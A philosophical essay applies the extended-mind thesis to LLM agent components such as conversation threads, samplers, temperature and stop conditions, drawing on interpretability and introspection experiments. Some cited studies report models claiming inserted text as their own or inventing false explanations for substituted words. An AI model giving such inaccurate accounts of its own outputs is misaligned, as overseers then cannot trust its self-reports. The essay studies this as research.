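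Birch would deny that there is a thread of the right kind. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he holds that the transcript is the only link between steps and carries too little to join mental states over time. Keeling and Street reply that a character's mental states can build on one another whatever is producing them, as the Dread Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride* remains one character while a series of men take over the name. Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the transcript links the steps. As a network processes each token, it computes internal values for that position, and later positions draw on them. Providers keep these values in a cache. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links feeding the prediction that follows the first hundred tokens in Llama 3 70B, a network much smaller than the leading ones.

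Their answer helps against Birch, but it also counts against treating the thread as the subject. A different network can't use the cached values, so if a conversation moves to another network partway through, the new one has to process the transcript from the beginning and build its own. Had the switch come just after "His hunger", the new network might have ended the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit", because the first network's plan was not in the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation hosts two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would say it is one thread. In an agent that uses several networks, the harness decides which one acts at each step, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes. So on Beckmann and Butlin's view, a routing rule in the harness can end one subject and start another, which makes it odd to describe the rule as a resource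 the subject uses.

Trimming raises a similar difficulty for Chalmers. His definition of a thread requires the conversation's history to reach the next instance, but Ark's controller forwards only the four latest iterations and a summary. Either a long Ark run is not a single thread, or part of the history is enough and the definition needs to specify how much. Congdon argues that developers could in principle alternate between two companies' networks token by token, and he expects, though he hasn't tried it, that the text would still be coherent. He infers that threads exist, if at all, only at the scale of single tokens, which brings back the problem of a subject too brief to meet the criteria.

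The thread is still the most useful of the four candidates for testing orchestration code, because it lasts over time and its initial definition excludes most of the code. But the code largely determines where a thread begins and ends, whereas Otto's notebook does not determine Otto's boundaries.

### Does the network perceive its own words or recall them?

In step 3 of the shop run, the sampler picks a token of the edit, the code appends it, and the network processes it as input. This could be like Otto reading his notebook or like Inga remembering. Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Otto gets his information by perception, while Inga gets hers more directly. They replied that the objection begs the question, because if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them stays within that system. The only deep difference they accepted was that looking something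 up feels like perceiving, which they thought irrelevant to belief. The robot in the film *The Terminator*, for example, still recalls facts even though they appear as text across its field of view.

Chalmers later called part of this a stretch, since Otto plainly sees the notebook. He now proposes that external things can become part of a subject's cognition through the subject's perceiving and acting on them. He emphasises perception and action because of a case of Clark's, in which a woman called Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit wired to her brain. Leading critics of the extended mind, such as Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, accept that Diva's circuit is part of her thinking, so the controversial claim must be stronger than that. Chalmers offers "sensorimotor interaction" as an alternative wording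 to avoid disputes over whether Otto "really" perceives.

An agent's neural network receives all its input as tokens, including the user's request, test results and its own earlier output, and it processes them all with the same weights. If taking in a token is perceiving, the network perceives its own words as well as the test results. Otherwise it perceives neither.

The network does, however, process its own tokens differently from the user's. In a small experiment on the open network Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin tracked an internal signal that distinguishes the usual helpful-assistant character from others, during a conversation that gradually draws the network into claiming to be conscious. Forcing the signal back towards the assistant while the network generated its replies hardly changed the signal's readings on the user's words. They infer that the network's character is active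 only during its own tokens, and that the network uses the same signal to model the user during the user's tokens.

In a second experiment, they left the transcript of such a conversation unchanged and altered only the cached values at the positions of the network's own words. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered network always answered that it was a ghost in the machine, while the altered one always answered that it was a language model. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary and did not test text that comes from tools, but the second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network only rereads what it wrote.

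So an earlier word reaches a later step by two routes. The token goes out through the sampler and comes back as input, which resembles Otto's writing and reading. The cached values pass from one position to the next without going through the sampler, which resembles Inga's memory or Diva's wiring. The resemblance to Otto is imperfect, because if the cache is lost, reprocessing the old transcript restores the network's original internal values almost exactly, whereas a person who rereads an old diary doesn't get the original state of mind back.

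Chalmers considers the strongest objection to the extended mind to be that the mental lies between perception and action, so anything a subject reaches only by perceiving and acting is outside its mind. He doesn't think this is decisive, because the explanatory work that beliefs do need not stop at that boundary. How the objection applies to an agent depends on the choice of subject. If the subject is the network, every output token is an action and every input token is a perception, so the sampler is outside the boundary. If the subject is the thread, it is more natural to call the arrival of a test result a perception and the execution of a finished tool request an action. The sampler and the small loop then operate between perception and action, inside the objection's boundary, and the loop controller is at the boundary, carrying requests out and bringing results in.

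## Sampling code

The sampler is the shortest and most frequently run part of the orchestration code. The core subject here is the thread, the series of network runs that share one history.

### From scores to a token

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so the sampler first converts them into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which `z_i` is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature:

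```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the values add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores before the conversion, and a high one narrows them.

In step 3 of the shop example, the agent is writing the corrected line and has got as far as `(page - 1) *`. Suppose only three tokens could come next: `10` with a score of 2, `size` with a score of 1 and `page` with a score of 0.

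| Temperature | `10` | `size` | `page` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the code skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

At other temperatures the code often removes unlikely tokens before it draws. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. In the example at temperature 1, either *k* = 2 or *p* = 0.9 removes `page`, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they add up to 1 again. According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the code removes these tokens because a draw from the full vocabulary occasionally picks a very improbable one, and the text can then degenerate. The code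 can also remove every token that would break a required format, which helps the loop controller read tool requests.

To draw a token, the code lays the remaining probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a random number in that range. Without any cut, at temperature 1, `10` occupies the range from 0 to 0.67, `size` from 0.67 to 0.91, and `page` the rest. A random number of 0.70 therefore selects `size`, but at temperature 0.5 the same number selects `10`. The network's scores are identical in both cases, but the agent writes a different line of code. If it writes `size` and the shop's program has no variable with that name, the tests in step 4 fail.

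The sampler therefore selects one token and usually introduces chance into the selection. These two functions are separable, because at temperature 0 the sampler still selects a token but chance plays no part.

### Always there, with settings from outside

The sampler meets the availability condition more fully than Otto's notebook does, because it acts at every token. Access is easy too, since the thread doesn't have to request anything or wait.

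The settings are less constant. The developer's program can send a temperature with each call, so it could use 0 for the edit in step 3 and 1 for the closing message in step 5. No notice of the change appears in the thread. Some providers don't let the developer set the temperature. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 networks can count and repeated part of the measurement on nine that offer no temperature control.

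A change of settings does not by itself put the sampler outside the mind, since Clark and Chalmers don't require a coupling to be permanent. Replacing the sampler also loses less than replacing Otto's notebook would, because the notebook contains everything he has written down and the sampler holds no record of the thread's past. Some way of selecting tokens is always available, but any particular way is available only as long as the caller or the provider keeps it. The disputed past-endorsement condition fails in either case, because no thread ever considered its sampler and accepted it.

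### Words the network did not choose

Code adds each drawn token to the reply at once, so the network cannot reject it, and the next run processes the token as part of its own reply. Later tokens can retract it, as when a reply continues with "wait, that should be 10". Endorsement counts for more if the thread could have checked the draw, and researchers have tested whether it can mostly by inserting text the network didn't generate into its reply.

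*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025) reports such a test on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed the network a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the network had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Across 50 pairs of sentence and word, the network usually said it was an accident.

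Lindsey then tried to make the network accept the word by adding the pattern of internal activity that represents bread while the network processed the sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Adding the same pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect. The network thus seems to compare the word with what it had been about to say, at least when someone asks.

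This result helps the endorsement condition in one respect, because a thread can disown a word in its own reply, unlike Gertler's Elsa, who cannot resist her demon. But a working sampler would almost never pick a random word like the one in the test. It draws from the network's own probabilities, and `size`, at 0.24, was among the words the network was likely to write. A check against prior intentions would therefore let nearly every ordinary draw through. The test shows that a thread can reject the output of a badly broken sampler, but gives little evidence of whether it scrutinises a working one.

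The check also seems to run only on request. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open network from Meta, to think of a food and say why it was interesting, but began the answer with "Haggis is". They asked it to report afterwards whether someone had supplied the opening. In five subject areas, the network put the probability that someone had at 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the cached values for the user's question with values from a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the comparison must happen then. This is much like Otto, who ordinarily acts on an entry without examining it but could examine it if somebody raised a doubt.

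Results for longer insertions are more mixed. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used trivial questions on which a network has a stable preference, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster video games. They inserted text favouring the other option into the network's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, then asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful prompting tested, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

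In a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but claimed the inserted text as its own. The thread didn't endorse the text in practice, since it didn't continue from it, even though its report about the text was wrong. The insertions were at least a couple of dozen words long and argued for a position, so they gave the network far more to resist than a single sampled token does. When Wang and colleagues only asked networks to continue a conversation that contained a replaced turn, almost none remarked on the replacement.

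*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found less of this ability in four open networks, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Without a warning that someone might have edited their reasoning, the networks detected edits at chance. With a warning, they did only modestly better, and often not significantly so even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. They were also about as good at detecting edits in another network's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues infer that the networks detect odd reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

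#### A tampered sampler

All these experiments alter text before the network continues from it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) is closer to changing the sampler, because it alters text while the network is writing. Whenever the network's next token was "the", Cetoli's code replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the network continued from there. Each of 19 open networks answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 substitutes, for 10,100 trials per network. The sampler was greedy, so every other token was the network's top choice.

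In all 19 networks, the swap lowered the probability that the network assigned to its own next eight tokens, compared with an undisturbed answer. The average drop ranged from about 6% to about 42%, converted from Cetoli's logarithmic measure. The visible reactions varied much more. Depending on the network, 1 to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, and 62 to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted.

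The replies that did comment on the odd word usually gave a false explanation. Some blamed a typing error in the user's question. One, from Google's Gemma 3 27B, claimed the word was meant to be playful. Cetoli tested only networks small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the rates may not carry over to the leading ones. Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that stronger networks would notice the odd word more often.

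Cetoli's results separate distrust of a word from distrust of its source, which coincide in Otto's case. When Otto notices tampering, he becomes wary of the notebook itself. The threads in this experiment sometimes distrusted a word but almost never the process that had put it there. They blamed themselves or the user instead. By Clark's measure of how far a subject guards against a source, the sampler looks very much like an internal source.

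Two other results help to explain why. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a network tended to stick with an earlier answer that it could see, but only if the answer was its own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another network, the network changed it 33.2% of the time with the answer in view and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. A drawn token becomes part of the network's own reply, so the same bias probably favors it.

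The text also contains too little information to check a draw. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which fifteen networks were told, in a calm tone, that they had chosen an option they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 1.5% of cases when its earlier reasoning was in the conversation and in 51.7% when only its choice was. After a draw, the text contains `size` but not the 0.67 probability of `10`. Only the cached values still reflect what else the network might have written.

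#### Can a thread tell its own temperature?

The experiments above concern the sampler's output, but a subject might also be able to check the sampler's settings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's early Gemini Pro 1.0 model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged the temperature low. At 1.5, it wrote an extravagant sentence about hordes stampeding for love and judged the temperature high. Comșa and Shanahan offer this as a conceptual example, not a measurement, and note that the answers were not always right. They count it as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report.

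In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four networks from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about real and imaginary creatures. The networks nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the networks judged temperature no better than chance, and a network did no better on its own sentences than other networks did. Song and colleagues compare Comșa and Shanahan's case to a sleeper whose temperature someone else takes. They say that if the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, that isn't introspection.

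For the endorsement condition, a thread accepts its sampler's settings by default, because it has no reliable way to find out what they are. That doesn't show that the sampler is external, since Inga can't report how noisy her neurons are either, and her memory is still part of her mind.

The disagreement also depends on where one draws the boundary of the thinker. Comșa and Shanahan call the temperature an internal property, though they acknowledge in a footnote, citing Clark and Chalmers, that the line between internal and external is blurred. If the sampler is outside the thinker, even a perfect report of the temperature would be knowledge of something external, not introspection. So the experiment can't show that the sampler is part of the thinker, since calling the report introspection already assumes it is.

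Overall, the sampler meets the endorsement condition, but in good part because ordinary draws contain little for a thread to reject. Threads can reject a strange word, and stronger networks do so more often. None of these experiments found a thread that had become suspicious of its sampler.

### How a draw changes the next scores

The model and the sampling code are coupled in both directions, since the model's scores set the probabilities for the draw and the drawn token becomes part of the model's next input.

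Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the return path. They used entropy, a number that is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The scores in the worked example have an entropy of about 0.83 at temperature 1. Entropy is also the average surprise to expect from a draw, where the surprise of a token is −ln *p*. Drawing `10` has a surprise of 0.41, which is less than expected, and drawing `page` has a surprise of 2.41, nearly three times the expected amount. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, the entropy of the next set of scores changed roughly in proportion to this excess:

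```
(H' − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β
```

Here *H* is the entropy before the draw, *H'* the entropy after it and *S* the surprise of the token. The slope *a* was similar in every setting tested. The constant *β* was near zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, so the network became more certain there even after a token of average surprise. Artificially strengthening the network's internal signal of surprise raised the entropy, which is good evidence that the signal is a cause and not a by-product.

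The sampler's settings therefore affect the network as well as the text. At temperature 1, the entropy of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B stayed about the same throughout a text. At lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, and at a high temperature it rose. Lowering the temperature changes the odds of each draw and, after some hundreds of tokens, also changes the scores that the network computes. In this respect the sampler is more like the Scrabble player's tiles than a power supply.

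The sampler usually doesn't learn or keep a record of earlier choices. It receives scores and returns a token, and the text stores the token. Scrabble tiles don't learn either, but they hold the player's last arrangement.

A more serious limit is that sampling makes little difference to most tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey report a median entropy of 0.02 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B on its own replies. With only two possible tokens, that entropy would mean odds of about 99.7 to 0.3, and almost any sampler would pick the same one. On web text the median was 1.74. The sampler and the network jointly govern a reply mainly at the few points where several tokens are plausible, as with `10` and `size`.

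### Would a random draw in a brain be thinking?

The parity principle asks us to imagine moving an outside process inside, and an engineer can actually do this with the temperature. The network's last step multiplies its internal values by a table of weights and adds constants to get the scores. Dividing those weights and constants by *T* gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the scores by *T* afterwards. So the temperature could move into the network without changing any output, and it would be strange if that move turned it from a tool into a part of the thinking. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that use a trained component to set the temperature, either learning it from the context or predicting a new one at each step.

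The draw is harder to judge. In Wheeler's version of the test, we imagine a person whose brain forms graded tendencies towards several words, then uses a small circuit to settle on one, partly at random. We then have to decide whether that circuit would be doing some of the thinking.

One argument for counting sampling code as part of an agent's mind is that a speaker has to settle on a word to say anything, so the process that turns competing tendencies into one word looks like part of composing a sentence. If psychologists found a circuit that did this in people, they would naturally include it in an account of how people speak. Randomness can also improve the results. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes that greedy decoding often gives repetitive, low-quality output, and that programmers see temperature as a trade-off between exploring a space of solutions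 and exploiting the best-looking one. If an agent attempts the shop repair five times from the same text at temperature 0, it should write the same fix each time. At temperature 1, some attempts may try something else, and one of those may work where the temperature 0 fix fails. If a person did this, we would probably call it trying out ideas.

The argument against counting sampling code as part of an agent's mind is that the random draw has no access to what the options mean. When someone who can't choose between two restaurants tosses a coin, weighing the options is thinking, but the toss is only a way to stop. Putting the coin inside the head, as a neuron that fires at random, wouldn't make the toss thinking, and the parity principle requires us to treat the inner and outer coins alike. Top-*k* and top-*p* sampling support the same view, that the network's thinking tolerates the noise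 but doesn't include it, because their purpose is to limit the harm a random draw can do.

Asvin G. and Lindsey have some evidence on which description fits. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, with and without chat training, eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food or a philosopher, and collected 50 replies to each at temperature 1. The chat version gave its most common topic much more often than the other version did, and it named fewer different topics. In the chat version, then, the network largely determines the topic before the first draw, and the sampler mostly carries it out. In the other version, the probabilities are spread over many topics, so the draw often decides the topic. The case for counting the draw as part of the thinking therefore depends on how much the network leaves open, which training can change.

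Making the final choice doesn't settle whether a component is part of the mind. Butler's rule places the mind wherever the final choice is made. In an agent, the sampler makes the final choice of every token, so the rule would put a few lines of code inside the mind and leave the network outside, which almost nobody would accept.

Leaving aside whether a draw can have any meaning of its own, the criteria give different verdicts on selection and on chance:

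| Criterion | Selecting one token | Letting chance affect the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Met at every token | Up to the caller or provider; absent at temperature 0 |
| Endorsement | Met, largely by default | Met by default, since threads can't tell their temperature |
| Two-way coupling | Met | Met where several tokens are in contention |
| Parity | Plausibly met | Doubtful, except where variation helps a search |

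Selecting the next word can thus reasonably be counted as part of a thread's thinking while a reply is under way. This applies to the function of selection rather than to any particular program, since greedy decoding and a weighted draw would both perform it. The case for counting chance is weaker, and there is hardly any case when the network is nearly certain of its next word.

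## Stop conditions

The sampler selects the end marker as it would any other token, but selecting it stops generation. Agents also stop for other reasons, and engineers use "stopping" for at least four cases that differ in where the signal comes from.

### Four mechanisms with one name

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels that show a program why a reply ended. Claude may have completed it naturally, requested a tool, produced a string that the developer listed in advance, or reached a length limit. After the reply arrives, the developer's controller separately checks whether the work is done and, if it isn't, calls the network again.

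| Mechanism | Source of the signal | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| End marker | The network gives the marker a high score, and the sampler picks it. | It closes all four replies. The last has no tool request, so the run ends too. |
| Stop string | The developer lists a string, and the code halts when the reply contains it. | The example has none. |
| Cap | Someone sets a maximum of tokens, turns, time or money, and the code counts. | A cap of three turns ends the run after the tests pass but before the closing message. |
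| Send-back | The agent reports that it is done, and the controller runs a check. If the check fails, the run continues. | It would act if the agent reported a repair while the test still failed. |

Send-back replaces the line of the pseudocode that returns any reply without a tool request:

```
if reply contains no tool request:
    if tests_pass(): return reply
    text = text + test_report
    continue with the next turn
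```

Suppose the agent uses an undefined variable, `size`, in step 3, then skips the test run and reports success. With the plain loop, the user gets a broken program. With send-back, the controller runs the test, adds the error to the text and gives the agent another turn.

A stop string can work in two ways, depending on whether the request mentions it. A code sample in Anthropic's *handling stop reasons* lists "END" and "STOP" as stop strings, and its request asks Claude to generate text until it says END. The string then does the same job as an end marker, because the network has the information that END closes the reply. If the request didn't mention END, the code would make the same comparison and still halt on it, so an agent editing a database query that contains the keyword END would stop mid-edit.

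### The alarm clock and the sense of having finished

Two people are each adding up a long bill. One stops because she has entered the last item and the total looks right, the other because an alarm clock rings. A psychological account of how people add would include the first person's sense of having finished. To apply the parity principle to the alarm, we imagine it as an implant in the second person's head that halts all thought about the bill after ten minutes. Even inside the head, the implant wouldn't be part of the adding, just as fainting wouldn't be.

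The alarm fails the test whether it is inside or outside the head, because what sets it off has nothing to do with progress on the sum. It would ring at the same moment if the person had been staring out of the window, whereas the sense of having finished depends on how far the person has got with the sum. The distinction is a matter of degree, since people also stop out of boredom or fatigue, which depend only loosely on the state of the work.

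The end marker is like a person's sense of having finished, because the network computes its score from the whole text so far. The code only tests whether the chosen token is the marker. One could count this test as part of the thinking, since it completes the function of finishing, or compare it to the nerve that stops a person's hand once they have judged a sum complete. By the parity principle, the end marker is clearly part of the thinking, but it is unclear whether the test is.

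A length cap is like an alarm clock because it stops the reply at a set length, whether or not the reply is complete. A stop string is also like an alarm clock, unless the network uses it to finish the reply.

Some stop rules are outside the network but depend on the state of its reasoning. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), code monitors the network's confidence in its answer and ends the reasoning when confidence crosses an upper threshold. A lower threshold ends reasoning that seems unlikely to reach a correct answer. A person sets the level of risk, and the method derives the thresholds from it.

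*SLPO* (2026) puts a similar rule inside the network. It concerns networks that reason in internal values instead of words, usually for a fixed number of steps. The method adds a stopping head, a small component that computes from the internal values a probability of stopping at each step. If ρ_t is that probability at step *t*, the probability of stopping at exactly that step is

```
P(stop at t) = ρ_t × (1 − ρ_1) × (1 − ρ_2) × ... × (1 − ρ_(t−1))
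```

Suppose a network's stopping head gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for stopping at each of the first three steps, having not stopped earlier. The chance of stopping at the third is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Training first makes stopping more likely at lengths that lead to a correct answer, and later rewards correct answers directly. If the stopping head is part of the network's reasoning, the parity principle favours also counting an external monitor that does the same job from similar information.

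### Criteria that need a next step

The other criteria were written for resources that a thinker keeps using, and they fit a halt badly. The checks for an end marker, a stop string and a token cap all run after every token, so each is reliably available and takes effect without effort. The availability condition also requires typical use. The end-marker check meets that requirement because replies ordinarily end that way, but a generous cap doesn't, since a limit of a hundred turns makes no difference to the four-turn shop run.

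The endorsement condition clearly applies only when the thread continues after a stop, as it does after a send-back. If a cap ends the run, the thread has no later step in which to accept or reject the stop, so the condition can't be applied.

Two-way coupling is weak when the agent doesn't know about the cap. Each new token uses up some of the allowance, but the allowance affects the thread only once, when it runs out. The Scrabble player's tiles, by contrast, influence each new idea.

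### Forced continuation

Researchers have also overridden the network's own signal to stop. Reasoning networks generate long reasoning before their answer and close it with an end-of-thinking marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,000 questions paired with worked reasoning, then controlled how long it thought with a technique they called budget forcing. To lengthen the thinking, the code suppressed the end-of-thinking marker and added "Wait", and the network continued. To shorten it, the code cut the thinking off and made the network answer.

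Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of thirty. It levelled off at six forced continuations, and beyond that the network tended to fall into repetitive loops. A follow-up network, s1.1, gained nothing on AIME from the technique.

Later results for forced continuation are no better. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it largely matched ordinary accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek network and could lower accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter one. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), the accuracy of a much smaller network fell as the number of forced continuations grew. In one of its examples, the network reached the same correct solution again after two forced continuations. After the next, it reopened parts of the problem that it had already settled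 and ended with a wrong answer.

The "Wait" rule prolongs the work whether or not anything remains to be done, so by the parity test it is no more cognitive than a cap.

The gain in *s1* shows that the stopping point affects the quality of reasoning, but not whose reasoning the stop rule belongs to. If a teacher tells a pupil to look over an answer again and the pupil finds a mistake, the pupil does the checking and gets the better mark, but the instruction was the teacher's. The mark would be the same if the pupil had decided to look again without being told. A higher score is therefore consistent with the stop rule being part of the thinker or only acting on it, so the general objection that causal dependence doesn't amount to membership applies here too.

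### From forced lengths to learned ones

Since *s1*, developers have moved much of the control over length into training. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) kept the forced continuation but replaced "Wait" with a new token whose internal representation was learned through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its outputs earn. Anthropic's interface has shifted similarly. In Anthropic's *extended thinking*, the developer sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens. In adaptive thinking, described in Anthropic's *context windows*, Claude decides how much to think. *UniT* (2026) still uses forced continuation, applying it to networks that create and edit images. It suppresses the end marker and adds "Let's edit the image" when the network stops too early.

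A cap on length during training can become a habit. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small open networks by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The code cut off each attempt at a fixed length, and an attempt without an answer by then earned nothing. For one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on two years of AIME problems changed as follows:

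| Token limit during the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After it | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

The trained network did far better near the old cap and far worse well above it, because it no longer used the extra tokens. Across repeated training runs, its average output at the largest limit was about 6,200 tokens, down from 27,300 before training. To force a version trained at a 4,000-token cap to keep reasoning, Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the end-of-thinking marker and the answer, added "Wait" and repeated this up to four times. Accuracy on AIME at the 64,000-token limit stayed exactly the same. They infer that training had compressed the reasoning as well as making the network stop earlier, though they can't tell whether the network represents the cap itself.

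In another experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the same original network on its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. One set contained solutions that the network had ended by itself within 4,000 tokens, and the other contained longer solutions that code had cut off at that length before prompting for an answer. Accuracy at the 64,000-token limit was 83.0% after training on the first set, about the same as before, and 40.4% after training on the second. The two sets had the same maximum length, so whether solutions finish or are interrupted, a distinction philosophers also draw, has a large effect on what a network learns.

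Clark and Chalmers require an outside resource to be active during the task. The training cap is not active while the agent works, so by that standard it is not part of the agent's mind, only of its history. The habit it leaves is active, and it is in the network. Similarly, someone who has practised with a ten-minute alarm for months may finish in ten minutes without one. They have then learned a sense of having finished from the alarm, though possibly a poor one.

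### Limits the agent is told about

A cap can be hidden from the agent or announced to it. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the difference with a coding network of 30 billion parameters on 136 small programs, each containing a bug. In every turn the agent submitted a complete corrected program and learned only how many hidden tests it had passed. The main cap, 1,532 tokens, paid for about two attempts. Each condition covered 544 runs:

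| Condition | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|
| No cap, apart from a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% |
| Cap, with no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, with an unrelated sentence added to the instructions | 60.7% |
| Cap, with a sentence announcing it | 57.9% |

The announcement seemed to help by 4.4 points, but Nabi and colleagues found that the unrelated sentence helped by 7.2. A countdown in every turn did no better than a neutral line. However, the agent could do little planning because its only possible action was to submit another whole program, and the two models tested were open ones well below the frontier in capability.

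Other results suggest that networks need training to use such information. Muennighoff and colleagues found that stating a token limit in the prompt failed because their network couldn't count tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much budget they still needed. They found a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general strength and its awareness of its budget.

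Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained networks to use a budget. The agent's input text included its total and remaining budget at every turn, and the training penalised exceeding it. Before this training, a network of 9 billion parameters completed 37% of its tasks within 36 steps. Afterwards, the better versions made more calls to other programs per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. A version trained only on success made about one call per step, whatever the budget. The improvement carried over to budgets that were not in the training and to a different set of tasks.

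An announced limit that the agent uses fits the criteria much better than a hidden one. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that Claude receives while it works. In its example, an agent starts with 100,000 tokens and has about 95,000 left after its first reply. A tool result of 2,800 tokens and a further reply of 4,000 reduce that to about 88,200. Throughout the run, the thread's work lowers the number, which can in turn change the thread's next step. The countdown also has a good claim by parity, since a person's own sense of time passing would count as cognitive.

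This verdict rests on the countdown rather than the cap. Anthropic calls the task budget advisory and says that Claude may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing an action. The agent can consult the countdown like a watch while deciding when to finish, and its decision still reaches the code as an end marker. The separate enforced limit, `max_tokens`, is still like an alarm clock because it cuts the reply off.

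A harness may also combine the two. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent gets an update each time it uses another tenth of its allowance, and at nine tenths it gets the instruction "FINISH NOW". If it hasn't finished when the allowance runs out, the system submits the latest output, even if the agent would have chosen an earlier one.

A limit can also influence the network without appearing in the text. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes code that makes the end-of-thinking marker more likely near 95% of the budget and forces it at the limit. Before the limit, the network's scores still affect when thinking ends, but the thread contains no information about why an ending has become more likely. This resembles drowsiness more than planning, and it meets the endorsement condition only by default.

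Applying the criteria to announced limits can therefore have different results, even if the code that reports the budget is identical. The countdown made no measurable difference to Nabi and colleagues' agents, much as Mainen's agent had an index it didn't consult, so the second half of the availability condition fails. Lamb and colleagues' trained agents adjusted their work to the budget, so the condition holds for them.

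### Self-checking or a supervisor's order

Like the sense of having finished, send-back gives a signal that depends on the state of the work. If a person's brain compared each apparently finished answer with the goal and reopened the problem when they didn't match, we would call that double-checking and count it as thinking. By parity, the comparison in a send-back has a good claim to be cognitive.

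But a supervisor who returns a report with the words "the test still fails" makes the same comparison, and few people would say that this makes the supervisor part of the employee's mind. One feature that helps tell the cases apart is whether the standard is already the thread's own. In the shop example, the user asked for the failing test to pass, so a controller that runs the test holds the agent to a goal that was in the text from the beginning. If the controller instead rejected the repair because the file lacked comments, which nobody had mentioned, it would be giving the agent a new order.

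The other feature is how much the thread can do with the result. From a full error message that names `size` as an unknown variable, the agent can work out what to repair, just as it would after running the test itself. Nabi and colleagues' harness returned only the number of tests passed, which is closer to getting an exam mark than to checking one's own work. The agents could still use that number, and in a smaller set of 18 programs the repair rate rose from 63.0% with one attempt to 82.4% with four.

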